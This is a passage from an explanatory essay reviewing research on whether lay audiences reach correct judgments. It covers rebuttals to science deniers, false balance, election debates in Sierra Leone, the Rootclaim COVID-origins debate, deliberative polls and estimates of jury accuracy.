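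Schmid and Betsch randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the discussion. In the first, nobody answered the denier. In the second, a scientist replied with facts, such as the vaccine's good safety record. In the third, the scientist exposed the denier's technique, explaining that a demand for perfect safety cannot be met because no medical product, not even aspirin, is free of risk. The fourth combined both replies. Participants rated their intention to get vaccinated (or to act on climate change) before and after the discussion. The table gives the average change in each group, in points on a 100-point scale.

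| Experiment | People | No reply | Facts | Technique | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vaccine, German students | 112 | −19.9 | −9.0 | −7.6 | −5.6 |
| 2. Vaccine, German adults | 164 | −17.0 | −11.8 | −7.0 | −0.7 |
| 3. Vaccine, German adults | 201 | −15.5 | −2.8 | −10.6 | −4.2 |
| 4. Vaccine, US residents | 227 | −12.1 | −4.4 | −5.7 | −3.0 |
| 5. Climate change, Germans | 148 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
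| 6. Vaccine, US residents | 921 | −13.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 | −2.6 |

The replies limited the loss, but every group in the vaccine experiments still ended with a lower average intention than it started with. Averaged over those five experiments and weighted by sample size, intention fell by about 14 points without a reply and by three to five points with one. The combined reply in Experiment 2 nearly cancelled the loss, but only 40 people heard it. In Experiment 6, 341 people heard the same combination and their intention still fell by 2.6 points, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

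Hearing a reply of any kind improved intention by 0.57 standard deviations and attitudes by 0.49. Replying with facts improved intention by 0.33 and attitudes by 0.21, and exposing the technique improved each by 0.31. The figures for the separate strategies are lower partly because some people in each comparison group had heard the other kind of reply. Schmid and Betsch found no reliable advantage in combining the two strategies.

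It isn't clear how the replies worked. They may not have made the denier's arguments look weaker, since in Experiment 2 people who heard the technique exposed rated those arguments almost as highly as people who didn't, though the sample was small enough to have missed a modest difference. The replies didn't backfire among people who distrusted vaccines or among American conservatives. These groups were swayed the most when nobody answered the denier, and in several comparisons they benefited most from a reply. Schmid and Betsch treat these subgroup results as only suggestive.

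We can learn much more from the experiments in the table about how often people who start out right are misled (the reversal rate) than about how often people who start out wrong are corrected. Participants had just read that health authorities recommended the vaccine, and in the first two experiments their average intention to vaccinate was already about 70 to 77 out of 100 before the discussion. The scientist never made an opening case and only answered the denier. Under those conditions, views had a lot of room to get worse and not much to improve. An audience that began by rejecting the vaccine might have moved the other way, so the table is not enough to conclude that debating a settled question does harm.

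Schmid and Betsch's advice to scientists follows from the same comparison. They recommend turning up and replying if the denier will speak anyway, but refusing to take part if that would get the discussion cancelled.

### Equal numbers and the weight of evidence

A debate with one expert on each side doesn't show how many other experts agree with each. Journalists call this false balance when nearly all the experts are on one side. A listener who can't judge the arguments could reasonably go with the majority of experts, but the debate may make the experts look evenly split.

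Koehler tested whether people would still make this mistake when they had the exact numbers. In three online studies, people estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films from a table showing how many critics had given each a positive, mixed or negative review. Some people also read an extract from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such. The extracts made people slightly worse at separating films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The effect was between 0.29 and 0.59 standard deviations, and it was largest when people had to rate each extract and so could not skip it. Estimates for the good films fell by two to five points out of 100.

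A fourth study, with 393 people, used real opinions from a panel of economists. The panel largely agreed on two issues, including whether a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules (93% thought it would). It was split on two others, including whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Everyone saw the percentages, and some people also read one comment from an economist on each side. The comments made people perceive less agreement on the two high-consensus issues. They also made people less likely to say that there was enough agreement on these issues to guide government policy. The comments made little difference to perceived agreement on the split issues.

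Koehler suggests several possible reasons. People may fail to allow for how the comments were chosen, even when they know how it was done. Seeing two positions may lead them to think of an even split, or the conflict may make them feel less certain about everything. The studies don't separate these explanations. They also concern what people thought the experts believed, which may differ from what people came to believe themselves. The effects were modest, but Koehler expects a video of two experts arguing could have a stronger effect than a sentence or two of text.

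One remedy is to show the audience the weight of evidence. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested two ways of doing this with 887 participants, mostly German students, who watched a mock television discussion about the dysomeria vaccine. Some saw three scientists facing three deniers, and others saw five scientists facing one denier. Outnumbering the denier made no reliable difference, even in the experiment where all the guests spoke.

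In two of the three experiments, some participants also read a short explanation of false balance before the discussion. This warning reduced the loss in intention to get vaccinated, whether or not a scientist replied to the denier. Its effect was small, accounting for roughly 2% to 4% of the variation in how much intention changed, compared with 8% to 13% for a reply. The warning also reduced the damage to attitudes in one experiment, but not clearly in the other. As before, the discussion did harm overall.

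The warning described false balance in general and didn't say whether the coming discussion was an example of it. Because the dissenters were always wrong, the result doesn't show whether the warning made viewers more sensitive to weak evidence or more sceptical of any dissenter, including one with a good case.

A direct statement of what experts think may be more useful. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes research in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement emphasising the expert consensus. Koehler's results suggest that such a statement will not remove the effect of hearing one expert from each side, since the effect persisted even though his participants had the exact figures in front of them. Such a statement also helps only where a consensus exists and is correct.

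### What voters learned from debates in Sierra Leone

An election has no correct winner, but researchers can test whether voters know what the candidates propose and whether they vote for a candidate who shares their views. Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster tested both in *Debates*, their experiment on Sierra Leone's 2012 parliamentary election. Voters there had little information. Only one in four could name a single duty of a member of parliament, nearly 70% of adults could not read, and 89% of voters interviewed after voting had chosen the party historically associated with their ethnic group.

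Search for Common Ground, an organisation that promotes peace and reconciliation, hosted and filmed debates between the candidates in 14 constituencies. The moderator asked every candidate the same four policy questions, including whether they would vote for a bill reserving 30% of government positions for women. In the five weeks before the election, the team showed the films at public gatherings near a randomly chosen subset of 224 polling centres.

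People in the places with screenings knew more about politics in general and about the candidates' qualifications and policy positions. Their policy views were also closer to those of the candidate they voted for. The candidates whom an expert panel had judged the best debaters gained an average of 3.5 percentage points in the official results. They won votes from rival ethnic groups as well as their own, and the effects lasted for several weeks.

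Some of the change in votes may have come from campaigning, because candidates visited the places with screenings more often and gave out more gifts there. To isolate the effect of the debates, the researchers also had voters watch or listen to material individually. One group heard a journalist's account of the candidates' policies and qualifications, another watched clips that showed the candidates' personalities, and a third watched the whole debate on a tablet. All three changed what people thought of the candidates, but only the full debate changed whom they voted for and brought their votes closer to their policy views.

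The debate did better than the journalist's account, which is close to the neutral summary that debates ought to be compared with. This doesn't show that having an opponent made the difference, because only the debate group received both facts and personality. Views and votes could also match more closely if some people adopted the views of a candidate they already preferred.

Voters in this experiment had an easier task than the audiences who heard about vaccines or climate change. They could learn whether a candidate supported the quota by listening to the answer, without having to decide which of two speakers was telling the truth about something neither could show them. The experiment is good evidence that lay people can learn from a debate and act on what they learn, but weaker evidence that they can settle a factual dispute.

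### A long debate before two paid judges

The audiences described so far spent at most a few hours on a question. In a debate about the origin of COVID-19 that ended in early 2024, two judges spent about 100 hours each. Saar Wilf, the founder of Rootclaim, a project that estimates the probabilities of competing explanations, argued that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Peter Miller, who had never debated before, argued that it had passed naturally from animals to people. Each side staked $100,000.

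According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, the debaters agreed on the two judges and paid each judge $5,000. Will van Treuren has a doctorate and a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Both judges were therefore much better prepared than an ordinary lay judge, although neither specialised in the origins of pandemics.

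The debate had three sessions on different parts of the evidence, and Yuri Deigin argued the genetic evidence for Rootclaim's side. Before each session, the two sides exchanged slides, the judges sent written questions, and the debaters replied to the judges and to each other. In the session, each side spoke for about an hour and a half, and then there were several hours of questions and shorter exchanges. This format gave the debaters time to look up an unexpected claim and answer it, which speakers on a stage can't do.

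Both judges decided in favour of a natural origin. Nobody has established where the virus came from, so their verdict is an informed judgment that we can't mark right or wrong, and we can't use it to tell whether 100 hours of argument made them more accurate.

The dispute that followed raised a problem that could affect other debates. Both sides had put numbers on how strongly each piece of evidence favoured their explanation. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complained that Rootclaim had kept its numbers moderate to be fair to the other side, whereas Miller's were extreme. Wilf argued that when the judges couldn't tell who was right, they settled on something like an average, which favoured Miller.

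The arithmetic behind this complaint is sound, because a judge who averages the debaters' estimates rewards whichever debater exaggerates more. Suppose one debater says that a piece of evidence is 1,000 times likelier if the virus came from animals, and the other says it is ten times likelier if the virus came from a laboratory. A judge who takes the geometric mean of the two ratios gets √(1,000 × 1/10) = 10, so the evidence favours an animal origin by ten to one. If both debaters had claimed a factor of ten, their claims would have cancelled out.

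It is unclear whether this decided the verdict. Wilf had just lost $100,000, and the judges may have found Miller's case stronger. Some of Miller's most extreme odds were also not serious. *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, on Astral Codex Ten, withdrew the blog's earlier criticism of them after Miller explained that they were "100% trolling".

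## What do people learn in deliberative polls?

A deliberative poll gives a random sample of the public a weekend to consider an issue, rather than the 100 hours that each judge spent on the origin of COVID-19, which few people could spare. James Fishkin, a political scientist, devised the method to find out what people would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it properly. The first poll took place in Manchester in April 1994 and was about what to do about crime. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes how it worked and what changed.

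### The procedure

| Step | What happens | Is it adversarial? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Organisers pick people at random and invite them to take part | No |
| First survey | People answer questions about policies and facts | No |
| Briefing | Everyone receives a booklet of arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from opposing sides have checked | Partly. The experts may disagree about the text, but participants read one agreed version |
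| Small groups | Between ten and 20 people discuss the proposals with a trained moderator | No. Nobody has a side to defend, and the moderator raises arguments the group has missed |
| Questions to experts | Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with each other answers them | Yes |
| Second survey | Participants fill in the first questionnaire again, in private | No |
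| Control group | People who took no part answer the same questions at about the same times | No |

Almost half the working time in Manchester was adversarial. Participants spent three hours questioning experts, two hours questioning members of parliament from the three main parties, and five and a half hours in small groups. The adversarial part was milder than a debate, because the panels answered the participants' questions and nobody had to name a winner. The small groups don't vote or try to reach agreement, so participants never have to tell each other what they concluded.

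Luskin and colleagues count everything between the two surveys as a single treatment, including the weeks before the event, when many participants start to follow the news on the subject and talk about it at home. A control group shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

### The Manchester poll

Interviewers questioned 869 randomly selected voters, and 301 of them came to Manchester for the weekend and received a hotel room and £50 for attending. By the end, average opinion had moved by more than chance would explain on 35 of 52 questions. Participants became less punitive and more protective of suspects' rights. Agreement that more offenders should go to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale. The journalist Terry Kirby reported in the Independent that the share who thought prison effectively prevented crime fell from 57% to 38%.

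Average support for the death penalty hardly moved, although 42% of participants changed their answer. Some of these changes were probably noise, since people often answer the same question differently on two occasions. The Manchester poll had no control group to show how often this happened. Luskin and colleagues point out that a later American poll had two control groups, and that most of the changes in opinion there remained after comparison with them.

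The questionnaire also asked whether four statements about the legal system were true:

| Statement | Answer | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain has more prisoners than any other West European country | True | 50% | 80% |
| Britain has more life prisoners than all other European Community countries combined | True | 20% | 58% |
| A local magistrate's court can hold a jury trial | False | 58% | 68% |
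| British courts can sentence a murderer to death | False | 85% | 80% |

These are large gains. At least 60% of the people who first got the prison population question wrong got it right afterwards, and the share was higher if some of the others forgot the answer. Some of the new right answers may have been guesses, however, because "don't know" counted as wrong.

The fall on the last question is small and may be due to chance. It could also have happened because some participants came away with a general impression that British justice is harsh, which would lead them to the right answer on the first two questions and the wrong one on the last.

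Four more national polls followed in Britain by 1998, on Europe, the monarchy, the 1997 general election and the National Health Service. Luskin and colleagues report that in every deliberative poll up to the time they wrote, participants learned a significant amount and opinion changed on most questions. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* cites Fishkin's count that 72% of 58 measures of policy attitudes changed significantly across nine national polls.

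### America in One Room

The best-documented recent poll, America in One Room, took place in Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared the 523 registered voters who completed it with a control group of 844. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They could send questions to neutral fact-checkers, who replied during the event.

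Everyone rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. Republicans and Democrats started on opposite sides of 26 of these, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26, while the control group's views hardly changed. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%.

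Participants who started at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals. Some of this would happen without any discussion, because a person at the end of a scale can only move one way. But participants moved significantly more than people in the control group who started at the same extremes.

*America in One Room*, the organisers' summary, reports that participants' scores on seven factual questions rose from 46% to 60%, or about one more right answer each. The control group's score rose by one percentage point. One extra fact seems too little to explain opinion shifts of 40 points, though seven questions can cover only a small part of what people heard over a weekend.

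### How long the changes last

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues questioned the Dallas participants and the control group again ten months later, in July 2020. They turned each person's answers on the 26 partisan proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives the participants' averages.

| Subject | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
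|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the change had gone, except on health care. Once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, the overall effect on policy views seemed to have vanished. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for consulting the public, because the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. A lay judge who gives a verdict at the end of a debate also decides while the arguments are fresh. But the change may have faded because participants forgot good reasons, or because they heard better replies to those reasons once they got home.

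Other effects appeared only later. After ten months, participants were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, although the weekend itself hadn't improved their answers. They also followed the election campaign more closely than the control group did. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group.

Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening" that made participants more engaged voters. The difference may also partly reflect who took part. The share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 points higher in the control group, which was also slightly more conservative from the start. The researchers trace only about two points of Biden's support to the change in policy views over the weekend.

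### Did the people who learned most change most?

If learning causes the changes in opinion, people who learn more should change their opinions more. To test this in the Manchester poll, Luskin and colleagues measured learning by people's scores at the end of the weekend on seven questions about the law and politics. They didn't use the gain in each person's score because someone who gets every question right beforehand has no room to gain.

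They grouped the policy questions into five subjects. On four of them, people with higher final scores had moved further in the direction of the average shift. The difference in movement between people with a perfect score and people with zero was 7% to 10% of the length of the opinion scale, which is sizeable because the average shift on those subjects was only 3% to 6%. Knowledge made no difference on the fifth subject, the social causes of crime, such as how much time parents spend with their children.

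Luskin and colleagues conclude that the people who learned most changed their views most, but a footnote weakens this. Knowledge scores from before the event gave essentially the same results as scores from after it, so people who arrived knowing more also changed more. The researchers believe these people learned more over the weekend, because new information is easier to absorb for someone who already knows the background. But they may instead have been better at following an argument or readier to side with experts.

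The association also appears outside Manchester. Luskin and Fishkin, in *Deliberation and Learning*, report that learning and attitude change are often related across the series of polls. Involve reports that, in a poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, researchers found that gains in knowledge drove the change in opinion. But a test score can't show which of the things a person heard changed their mind.

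### Reading, listening and talking

Participants read, talk to each other and listen to experts, and any of these could cause the changes. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer followed a citizens' jury in Australia, in which a small group of members of the public studied an environmental question together. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer suggest that much of deliberation happens privately, as people think over what they have heard. The order of the phases may also have contributed, because whichever comes first has the most room to change people's minds.

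Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), avoided this problem in a poll around New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants discussed sharing revenue between towns first and expanding a local airport second, and the other half did the reverse. Halfway through, everyone had received the same invitation and briefing, but each half had discussed only one issue, so any difference between the halves should come from the sessions.

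According to J-PAL's summary, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, the sessions produced most of the change in opinion on revenue sharing, and the briefing and invitation did little. The sessions had a smaller effect on opinions about the airport, which people had already heard a great deal about. This fits the pattern in staged debates, where audiences moved most on subjects they probably knew least about. The poll had only 133 participants.

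The two studies divide the process in different places, which may explain why attitudes changed mostly before the discussion in Australia but mostly during the sessions in Connecticut. A citizens' jury normally hears and questions its expert witnesses in the information phase, whereas a deliberative poll includes the experts in the same sessions as the group discussion. Listening to experts answer questions could therefore have caused much of the change in both. Neither study isolates the effect of this step, which is the most adversarial part of a deliberative poll. The Connecticut result does suggest that a balanced booklet changes few minds by itself.

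### Who takes part, and what the tests cover

People who spend a weekend discussing policy may differ from people who decline. About a third of those interviewed in Manchester attended, and about one in eight in New Haven. Luskin and colleagues compared the Manchester participants with everyone else they had interviewed and found significant differences on 14 of 102 questions, when about five would be expected by chance. Most of the differences were small, and the clearest was in knowledge. On five of the eight factual questions, participants were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to be right. The researchers argue that participants therefore had less to learn, so the poll probably understates what a typical person would gain.

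That answers the worry about knowledge better than the worry about temperament, because volunteers may be more willing than other people to listen to an opponent. Fishkin and colleagues checked for this in Dallas, where participants and the control group started out almost equally likely to think that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. However, saying so in a survey is easier than changing one's mind in a room full of strangers.

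Another objection is that the knowledge tests favour topics the event covered. The Dallas organisers chose their seven questions from the topics participants had discussed. In Manchester, scores on the legal questions rose from 53% to 71%, while scores on general questions about British politics stayed at about 50%. Testing people on what they had a chance to learn is reasonable, and the Dallas control group shows that participants didn't learn it from the news. But the scores don't show whether the organisers chose the right facts to teach. Learning that Britain has the most prisoners in Western Europe might make a person doubt that more prison is the answer, and a different true fact might have pushed the same person the other way. The main protection against a slanted selection is the check by experts from opposing sides.

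### Do the groups polarise, or follow a few members?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push groups towards extremes. If most members of a group already lean one way, they will hear more arguments for that side, and some will shift further to fit in with the others. By this reasoning, a group that starts slightly in favour of harsher sentences should finish strongly in favour.

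Luskin and colleagues looked for this in the 20 Manchester groups on each of the five subjects, giving 100 cases. In 51 cases, the group started on one side of the average for all participants and moved further to that side. Members' opinions became more alike in 53 cases. Both figures are close to what one would expect if the groups had no consistent effect. A more detailed analysis found a modest pull towards the rest of the group, of about 4% of the opinion scale between the groups that started furthest apart.

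Luskin and other researchers later extended these tests to 21 deliberative polls in *Deliberative Distortions*. They also tested for domination, defined as movement towards the views of socially advantaged participants, such as men and the better educated. They found no strong or regular sign of either polarisation or domination. This measure would miss a bully who swayed the group but was poor, or whose views differed from those of other advantaged people.

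Most of this evidence comes from the people who developed the method, and in 2002 the research centre that Fishkin directed received fees from the trademark on the name, so an independent check is useful. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) studied a large experiment that randomly assigned people to small groups to discuss US government finances. Group members did not influence each other in the way Sunstein predicted.

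Sunstein could still be right about ordinary conversation despite these results. In a deliberative poll, random assignment gives most groups a mix of views, the moderator brings up neglected arguments, and nobody has to declare a position. Jurors also face a pressure that poll participants don't, because they have to agree on a verdict.

Trained moderators are also expensive, since each can handle only about a dozen people. Fishkin and colleagues describe an automated moderator that can run many small video discussions at once and is meant to keep them balanced. The Manchester and Dallas groups had human moderators, so their results can't show whether software would detect as well as a person does that a group has ignored an argument or that one member is intimidating the others.

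### Learning facts and judging disputed claims

The experts on the panels had no reason to disagree about how many prisoners Britain had. Like the voters in Sierra Leone, participants only had to hear and remember the answer, whereas a lay judge has to choose between conflicting answers.

The Manchester questionnaire also included a few disputed factual claims, including that prison makes people more likely to become hardened criminals. Average agreement with this claim rose only from 3.35 to 3.48 on the five-point scale, even though 57% of participants changed their answer. Over the same weekend, the share who knew that Britain had the most prisoners in Western Europe rose by 30 percentage points. The researchers could score answers about prisoner numbers, but not about the effects of prison, because that question had no agreed answer.

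Knowing more facts should still protect a judge against some false claims. After the weekend, an expert who said that Britain locked up unusually few people would have fooled fewer participants. But a misleading case can consist entirely of true statements. Two experts could accept the same prison figures, yet one could argue that prison had failed to reduce crime and the other that crime would have been worse without it. Remembering the figures wouldn't help a judge choose between these arguments.

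Niemeyer and colleagues, in *How Deliberation Happens*, try to measure the quality of reasoning directly. They look at whether people who agree about the relevant considerations also agree, to a similar degree, about what to do. Unlike a factual quiz, this tests whether a group's conclusions fit its reasons. But a group whose members had all accepted the same false claim could still score well on this measure.

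## How often do juries reach the right verdict?

Jurors, unlike people at a deliberative poll, have to decide whose account is true, but researchers seldom know whether a verdict was correct. DNA tests have exposed some wrongful convictions, even in death penalty cases, but few cases leave DNA evidence, and those that do aren't typical. Spencer (2007), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, showed that researchers can still estimate how often juries are right if someone else also gives a verdict on the same cases.

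Spencer distinguishes two meanings of a "right" verdict. On the omniscient view, it is the verdict an impartial observer with complete evidence would reach. On the procedural view, it is the verdict that properly applies the legal standard to the evidence in court. The two can differ because American criminal law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, on the principle that convicting an innocent person is far worse than freeing a guilty one. If the evidence makes each of ten defendants 80% likely to be guilty, and the law requires more certainty than that, the jury should acquit all ten, although about eight of them are guilty. Acquitting the guilty defendants would be a mistake on the omniscient view but not on the procedural view.

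### Do judges agree with juries?

The second verdict usually comes from the judge. In the 1950s the legal scholar Harry Kalven and the sociologist Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials without a jury. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the survey with 318 serious criminal trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The table counts a hung jury (one that cannot agree on a verdict) as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

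| | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

Juries were more lenient than judges in both periods. When judge and jury disagreed, the jury acquitted in about six out of seven cases in the 1950s and three out of four in the later trials.

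Agreement ranged from 64% in Washington and 66% in the Bronx to 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in Phoenix. The cases that reached trial may have been harder in some places than in others, because lawyers decide which cases to settle partly by what they expect local juries to do. The differences therefore don't necessarily mean that some places have better juries.

Much of the 78% agreement could also be due to chance, because judges and juries both convict most defendants. Spencer calculates that they would agree about 62% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated.

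### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability a, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They agree when both are right, which has probability a², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)²:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives:

a = ½(1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

With 78% agreement, a is ½(1 + √0.56), or about 87%. The equation's other solution, 13%, would mean that judges and juries are both usually wrong. Agreement alone can't rule this out, so Spencer assumes the higher figure. He left out hung juries, which raises agreement slightly, and got 89% for the 1950s trials and 87% for the later ones.

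Spencer thinks these figures are probably too high, because judge and jury hear the same witnesses and a convincing liar can fool both. If they disagree in 22 trials out of 100, one of them is wrong in each of those 22, so the jury is wrong in 11 if the two are equally accurate. The jury is also wrong when both are wrong. If they err independently, that adds fewer than two errors, and the jury is right in about 87 trials. But if misleading evidence fooled both in ten trials, they would still agree in 78 and the jury would be right in only 79.

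The estimate also falls if judges are more accurate than juries. If judges were ten points more accurate, the juries in the later study would be right 82% of the time, not 87%. If juries were more accurate than judges, the 87% estimate could be too low.

The judge also hears the same two advocates as the jury. If neither advocate brings out a fact that a neutral investigator would have found, judge and jury may both reach the wrong verdict, and the survey will count this as agreement. Every trial in these studies was adversarial, so the studies show how juries perform within that system but not how the same jurors would perform without it.

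Spencer's second estimate, from a statistical model that also used ratings of how strong the evidence was, put the juries' accuracy at 83% to 85%. In one version of the model, 72 of every 100 defendants should have been convicted and 28 acquitted. The juries wrongly acquitted about ten of the 72 and wrongly convicted about seven of the 28, so about a tenth of their convictions and a third of their acquittals were wrong. The judges would have wrongly acquitted one or two defendants and wrongly convicted about ten.

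By these figures, convicting every defendant would be correct 72% of the time. The juries were only about 11 percentage points more accurate overall, but they acquitted three-quarters of the people who should have gone free. Spencer warns against using the numbers for anything except planning further studies. The model used only 271 trials, and it doesn't show whether judge and jury both acquitted because the defendant was innocent or because the evidence was thin.

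### What predicts a verdict

In the later study, judges and jurors rated how strongly the evidence favoured conviction. The percentages below come from the counts that Eisenberg and colleagues published.

| Who rated the evidence | Rating | Trials | Judge would convict | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Weak | 26 | 27% | 46% |
| Judge | Medium | 149 | 78% | 61% |
| Judge | Strong | 113 | 99% | 87% |
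| Jury | Weak | 29 | 41% | 17% |
| Jury | Medium | 149 | 79% | 61% |
| Jury | Strong | 97 | 97% | 98% |

Judges' ratings of the evidence are a fairer test of juries than jurors' own ratings, since jurors who have just convicted somebody are likely to call the evidence strong. Juries convicted almost twice as often when the judge thought the evidence was strong as when the judge thought it was weak, so their verdicts do depend on the evidence.

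When the evidence was of medium strength, judges were more likely than juries to convict, regardless of who rated the evidence. Eisenberg and colleagues infer that juries require more proof than judges do. This is surprising because, in an older survey they cite, judges said proof beyond reasonable doubt meant an 89% probability of guilt, while jurors said 79%. If both groups had applied these thresholds, juries should have convicted more often.

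Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complicated evidence or law made judges and juries disagree more. Kalven and Zeisel had also concluded that jurors' misunderstanding of the evidence didn't cause the disagreement. These findings are encouraging, but judges are laypeople too when the evidence is scientific, and may misunderstand it in the same way as juries.

Judges and juries disagreed much more often in close cases. Spencer cites a reanalysis of 1,191 of Kalven and Zeisel's trials, in which judge and jury agreed 91% of the time when the judge called the evidence clear and 59% when the judge called it close. Putting those rates into the formula above gives an accuracy of about 95% in clear cases and 72% in close ones. Kalven and Zeisel suggested that close evidence "liberates" jurors to follow values outside the law, so some of the disagreement may be about what the defendant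 deserved rather than what happened. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber 2010) re-examined this idea.

Features of the trial other than the evidence also affect verdicts. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries and found consistent effects from the definitions of key legal terms, the verdicts available to the jury and the structure of the trial. A later review with the same title still concludes that juries generally weigh evidence well, and attributes their occasional errors to mental shortcuts that everybody uses.

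### The story model

Jurors hear evidence in fragments and out of order, often with no witness to the most important event. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, propose that jurors turn the fragments into a story about what happened, learn what each verdict requires, and choose the verdict that best fits their story. In *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), Hastie and Pennington describe what makes jurors confident in a story:

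- **Coverage:** it accounts for most of the evidence.
- **Coherence:** it has no contradictions, fits what the juror knows of the world, and has no important gaps, such as a missing motive.
- **Uniqueness:** no other coherent story explains the evidence.

Hastie and Pennington apply this to the 1995 trial in which a jury acquitted the former American football player O.J. Simpson of two murders. The prosecution told a single story that ran from Simpson's history of domestic violence to the victims' blood on his belongings. The defence told stories about the investigation, in which a racist detective planted blood and careless technicians contaminated the samples. These stories explained the same blood evidence, so the prosecution's story was no longer unique. They developed this account after the verdict and call it speculative.

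Earlier interviews had shown that jurors who chose different verdicts told different stories, but they might have chosen a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it. To test whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie played 130 students a summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for each side. Each side's statements came either in the order of the events (story order) or in the order witnesses had given them (witness order). The table shows how many students in each group convicted.

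| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Every group heard the same hundred statements, so the correct verdict was the same for all of them, yet the conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78%. The effects of ordering nearly cancelled out when both sides used the same order. This suggests that an opponent protects jurors from a skilled storyteller only if the opponent is about as skilled.

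The order of witnesses may also matter. Pennington (1982), a different researcher with the same surname, found in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* that mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses came first.

A false story can have coverage, coherence and uniqueness, especially if the other side doesn't know the facts that would contradict it. Jurors may also doubt a true story because it depends on a coincidence.

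### What deliberation adds

*Jury Research in America* cites several studies, including Kalven and Zeisel's, in which most jurors kept their initial opinion and the majority on the first ballot won about 90% of the time. Deliberation can therefore change accuracy by at most about ten percentage points compared with counting the first votes. The limit is probably lower, because some of the other juries hung, as 5.5% of all juries did in Kalven and Zeisel's survey.

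Suppose the first-ballot majority is right in 85 trials out of 100, and deliberation overturns it in five. Juries then reach the right verdict in 90 trials if all five majorities were wrong, and in 80 if all five were right. The 90% figure doesn't show which result is closer to the truth, because it doesn't separate wrong majorities that were corrected from right ones that were overturned.

*Jury Research in America* reports that jurors remember and understand more of the evidence when they deliberate as a group than they do alone. Some of this benefit may come before the first ballot, if the jurors talk before then.

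### How much the lawyer matters

Comparing the results of good and bad lawyers is usually misleading, because lawyers and clients choose each other and a famous lawyer may take easier cases. A few American courts have avoided this problem by assigning lawyers in rotation or at random.

From 1993, every fifth murder defendant in Philadelphia who couldn't afford a lawyer was assigned a public defender. The public defenders are salaried and work in pairs with an investigator. The other four defendants were assigned private lawyers, whom the county paid a flat fee. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) compared the results for 3,157 defendants. Because many defendants later changed lawyers, the study compared the groups as first assigned, then scaled up the difference to account for the switches.

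They estimate that public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19% (11 percentage points), life sentences by 62% (16 points) and expected time in prison by 24%. The evidence is stronger for the effect on life sentences than for the effect on convictions. Before the researchers adjusted for differences between defendants and cases, the effect on convictions was only five points and could have been due to chance. The adjusted effect is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Anderson had worked for the public defenders' organisation for eight years.

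If the 11-point estimate is right, the outcome of the murder charge depended on the type of lawyer for at least 11 in every 100 defendants. A defendant is either guilty of the murder or not, so in each of these cases one type of lawyer would have led to the wrong outcome. The study can't show which type, because a better defence lawyer may prevent the conviction of an innocent client or a guilty one.

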